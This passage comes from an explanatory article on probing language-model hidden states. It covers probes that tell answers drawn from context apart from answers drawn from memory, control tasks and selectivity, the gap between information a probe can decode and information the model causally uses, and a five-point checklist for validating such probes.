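To train their source-attribution probes, Boer and colleagues let the model write the answer and arranged the prompt so that only one source could supply it:

1. They took passages from Wikipedia and selected up to three named entities in each.
2. They used three kinds of prompt to test whether the model could produce the entity's name without seeing it. One success was enough for the entity to count as known.
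3. If the model knew the entity, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the name had to come from memory. If not, the name stayed in the passage and GPT-4o mini removed a different entity, so that both kinds of passage had gone through editing.
4. GPT-4o mini added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", for the model to complete.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, without any contradictory passages. But the two classes differ in more than the source of the answer. Known entities tend to be more famous, and an answer from the passage repeats a word already in the prompt. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the two classes. The probes scored much higher. The table gives their scores at the first generated token, then at the last token of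 the name.

| Model | Final layer only | Weighted blend of layers | Blend with a nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.841 / 0.854 | 0.918 / 0.947 | 0.920 / 0.954 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 / 0.904 | 0.922 / 0.958 | 0.933 / 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 / 0.867 | 0.912 / 0.935 | 0.926 / 0.949 |

Blending the layers improved the linear probe by 5 to 9 points, so the final layer isn't the best place to read the source. At the first generated token, the learned weights peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. At the end of the name they peaked earlier, at layers 14, 14 and 18. These weights locate the source information less precisely than separate accuracies for each layer would, because neighbouring layers hold similar information and a probe can divide the weight among them in many ways.

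The linear probe also worked on two datasets it hadn't trained on. It classified 94–100% of answers correctly on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, and 97–100% on WebQuestions, where there is no passage. Since each dataset contains only one class, a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have scored perfectly. To rule this out, Boer and colleagues paired facts that the model knew with irrelevant passages. The probe classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory.

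The probe might only be detecting whether the answer appears somewhere in the prompt, and this possibility is harder to rule out. It would explain most of these scores, and why the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when both sources could supply them. Boer and colleagues tested this by placing the right answer in an unrelated passage. With Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4% and the nonlinear probe's to 54.1%, close to guessing. The linear probe therefore detects more than the answer's presence in the prompt, but that presence often misleads it. Some of its apparent mistakes may be correct, since the model could be copying the answer from the unrelated passage.

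Boer and colleagues then compared the probe's output with the model's errors. When the model could answer from memory and the passage was irrelevant, errors were up to about 70% more common if the probe attributed the answer to the passage. When the model needed the passage, they were about 30% more common if the probe attributed the answer to memory. Many answers were wrong even when the source was right. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't make the model switch sources. A model that is about to make a mistake might also have unusual hidden states, which the probe could misclassify.

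### Learning the task instead of reading it

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may solve a task by memorising the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the real accuracy minus the control accuracy:

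| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the second can memorise almost anything, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Similarly, if "Rome" appears mostly in false statements during training, a conflict probe could learn to associate the word "Rome" with conflict.

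Control tasks can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words. A peak in accuracy may therefore mark the layer where a probe can memorise most easily.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this design. A word in the control task always keeps the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation, whereas real words can change category ("love" can be a noun or a verb). Selectivity therefore measures reliance on one shortcut, memorisation, and would not reveal a probe that relies on the length or style of an answer, as the probes in the answer-only audit may have done.

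### Present but unused

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) studied this with false claims that varied in how reliable they sounded. They presented the claim that the grass is purple as definite in one prompt and as an unverified rumour in another. Qwen2.5 7B followed the confident claim about 90% of the time and the rumour about 14% of the time.

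To find a direction that represents authority, they used prompts where the claim was true, and subtracted the average hidden state for rumours from the average for confident claims. They then turned to false claims and swapped only the component along this direction between matched prompts:

$$h' = h + (z_{\text{other}} - z)\,s, \qquad z = s^{\top}h$$

Here $s$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the hidden state's position along it. The outcome measure adds the effects of the two swaps:

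$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following the confident claim and the rumour, and the arrows mark the rates after a swap. When they made the swap at eight layers in turn, gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Swapping along random directions did almost nothing. Shih and colleagues describe this as reproducing 30–68% of the shift. But two complete swaps would score 200%, so each swap moved the answers only 15–34% of the way on average. Even so, this is causal evidence that the models use the information.

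The result was different when a direction learned from one kind of fact was tested on another. A direction learned from facts about states separated confident claims from rumours almost perfectly for facts about countries, and vice versa, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.995. But swapping along the direction learned from the other kind of fact had an effect of at most 0.038 at any single layer, although changing the wording changed the rate of following the claim by 45 to 49 percentage points.

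This comparison isn't quite fair, because a single-layer swap is weaker than swaps at eight layers. Shih and colleagues also ran the eight-layer version on questions about what objects are made of. A direction learned from questions about colour closed 8.5% of the gap, while one learned from questions about materials closed 57.4%. So even if a probe can read a direction across tasks, that direction may have little influence on the answer outside the task it came from.

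*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same distinction among the features that a single probe uses. Removing features that both the probe and the model used often flipped the model's output. Removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

An older result from long prompts also suggests, but doesn't establish, that models leave information unused. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. Probes at the last prompt token identified that document's position more often than the models answered correctly, a gap Lu and colleagues call "know but don't tell". The gap doesn't show that a model had the answer and failed to use it, because, as they acknowledge, finding the right document is easier than extracting an answer from it.

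### A peak in the wrong layer

A probe may read information best in a layer where that information no longer affects the model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example from a 12-layer image model that counts objects. They copied an object's hidden state from an image with two objects onto the object in an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although a probe could read the count only weakly from such states. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy was above 90%, but copying the state had no effect.

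The token that produces the model's answer showed a mismatch too. A probe could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token's state changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into this token, which would overwrite an earlier replacement.

In a language model, the final-layer state at "Tower" can't affect the answer, because no later layer can carry it to the last prompt token. A probe might still detect the conflict between Paris and Rome very accurately from that state. The same limit applies to the ProbeRAG probe, which reads final-layer states.

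*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B when they are given altered prompts. Restoring the original hidden states helped most in the early layers, but the signal that the model would fail became clear only in the late layers. This is partly expected, for the same reason that restoring records at layer 1 helped in the counting experiment. Patching curves therefore need to be interpreted as carefully as probing curves.

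### Checks for a probe on retrieved text

A probing result about retrieval should pass five checks before anyone treats it as evidence that a model uses its context:

1. **An answer-only baseline.** Train the same probe without the passage. It also helps to probe a different model that reads the same text, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did. A probe on the 70B model that had produced the responses reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, but one on an unrelated 1B model reached 0.72. Much of the signal was therefore available from the prompt.
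2. **Shuffled labels.** Repeat the training many times with random labels. The scores should fall to the level of guessing. All versions of a question should be on the same side of the split between training and test data, since otherwise the probe can memorise the question.
3. **Matched wording.** Each word should appear equally often in both classes. For example, one can place the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in both Paris and Rome, which gives two true and two false statements, and no single word reveals which are false. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes that identified what a user's request required were 94% accurate on ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but 60% accurate on requests with misleading wording. A classifier that only counted words fell from 83% to 39%, so the probes had still found something beyond the vocabulary.
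4. **Transfer to new data.** The new dataset should contain both classes and use a different format. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe scored 0.80 on HaluBench after training on it, but between 0.48 and 0.60 on the five other datasets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows why transfer can be informative. In a small model trained on subject–verb agreement, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural stayed at least 99% accurate on unfamiliar sentences. A probe for the number of distracting nouns, which the task doesn't require, failed badly.
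5. **A causal intervention at the same position and layer.** Change the hidden state that the probe reads and measure the answer. The kind of change matters. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), pushing states along the probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested, but replacing whole states at particular layers did. A failed push along one direction therefore doesn't show that the state is unimportant. The masking experiment by Paraselli and colleagues, which intervened at the entity token in chosen layers, is a good model.
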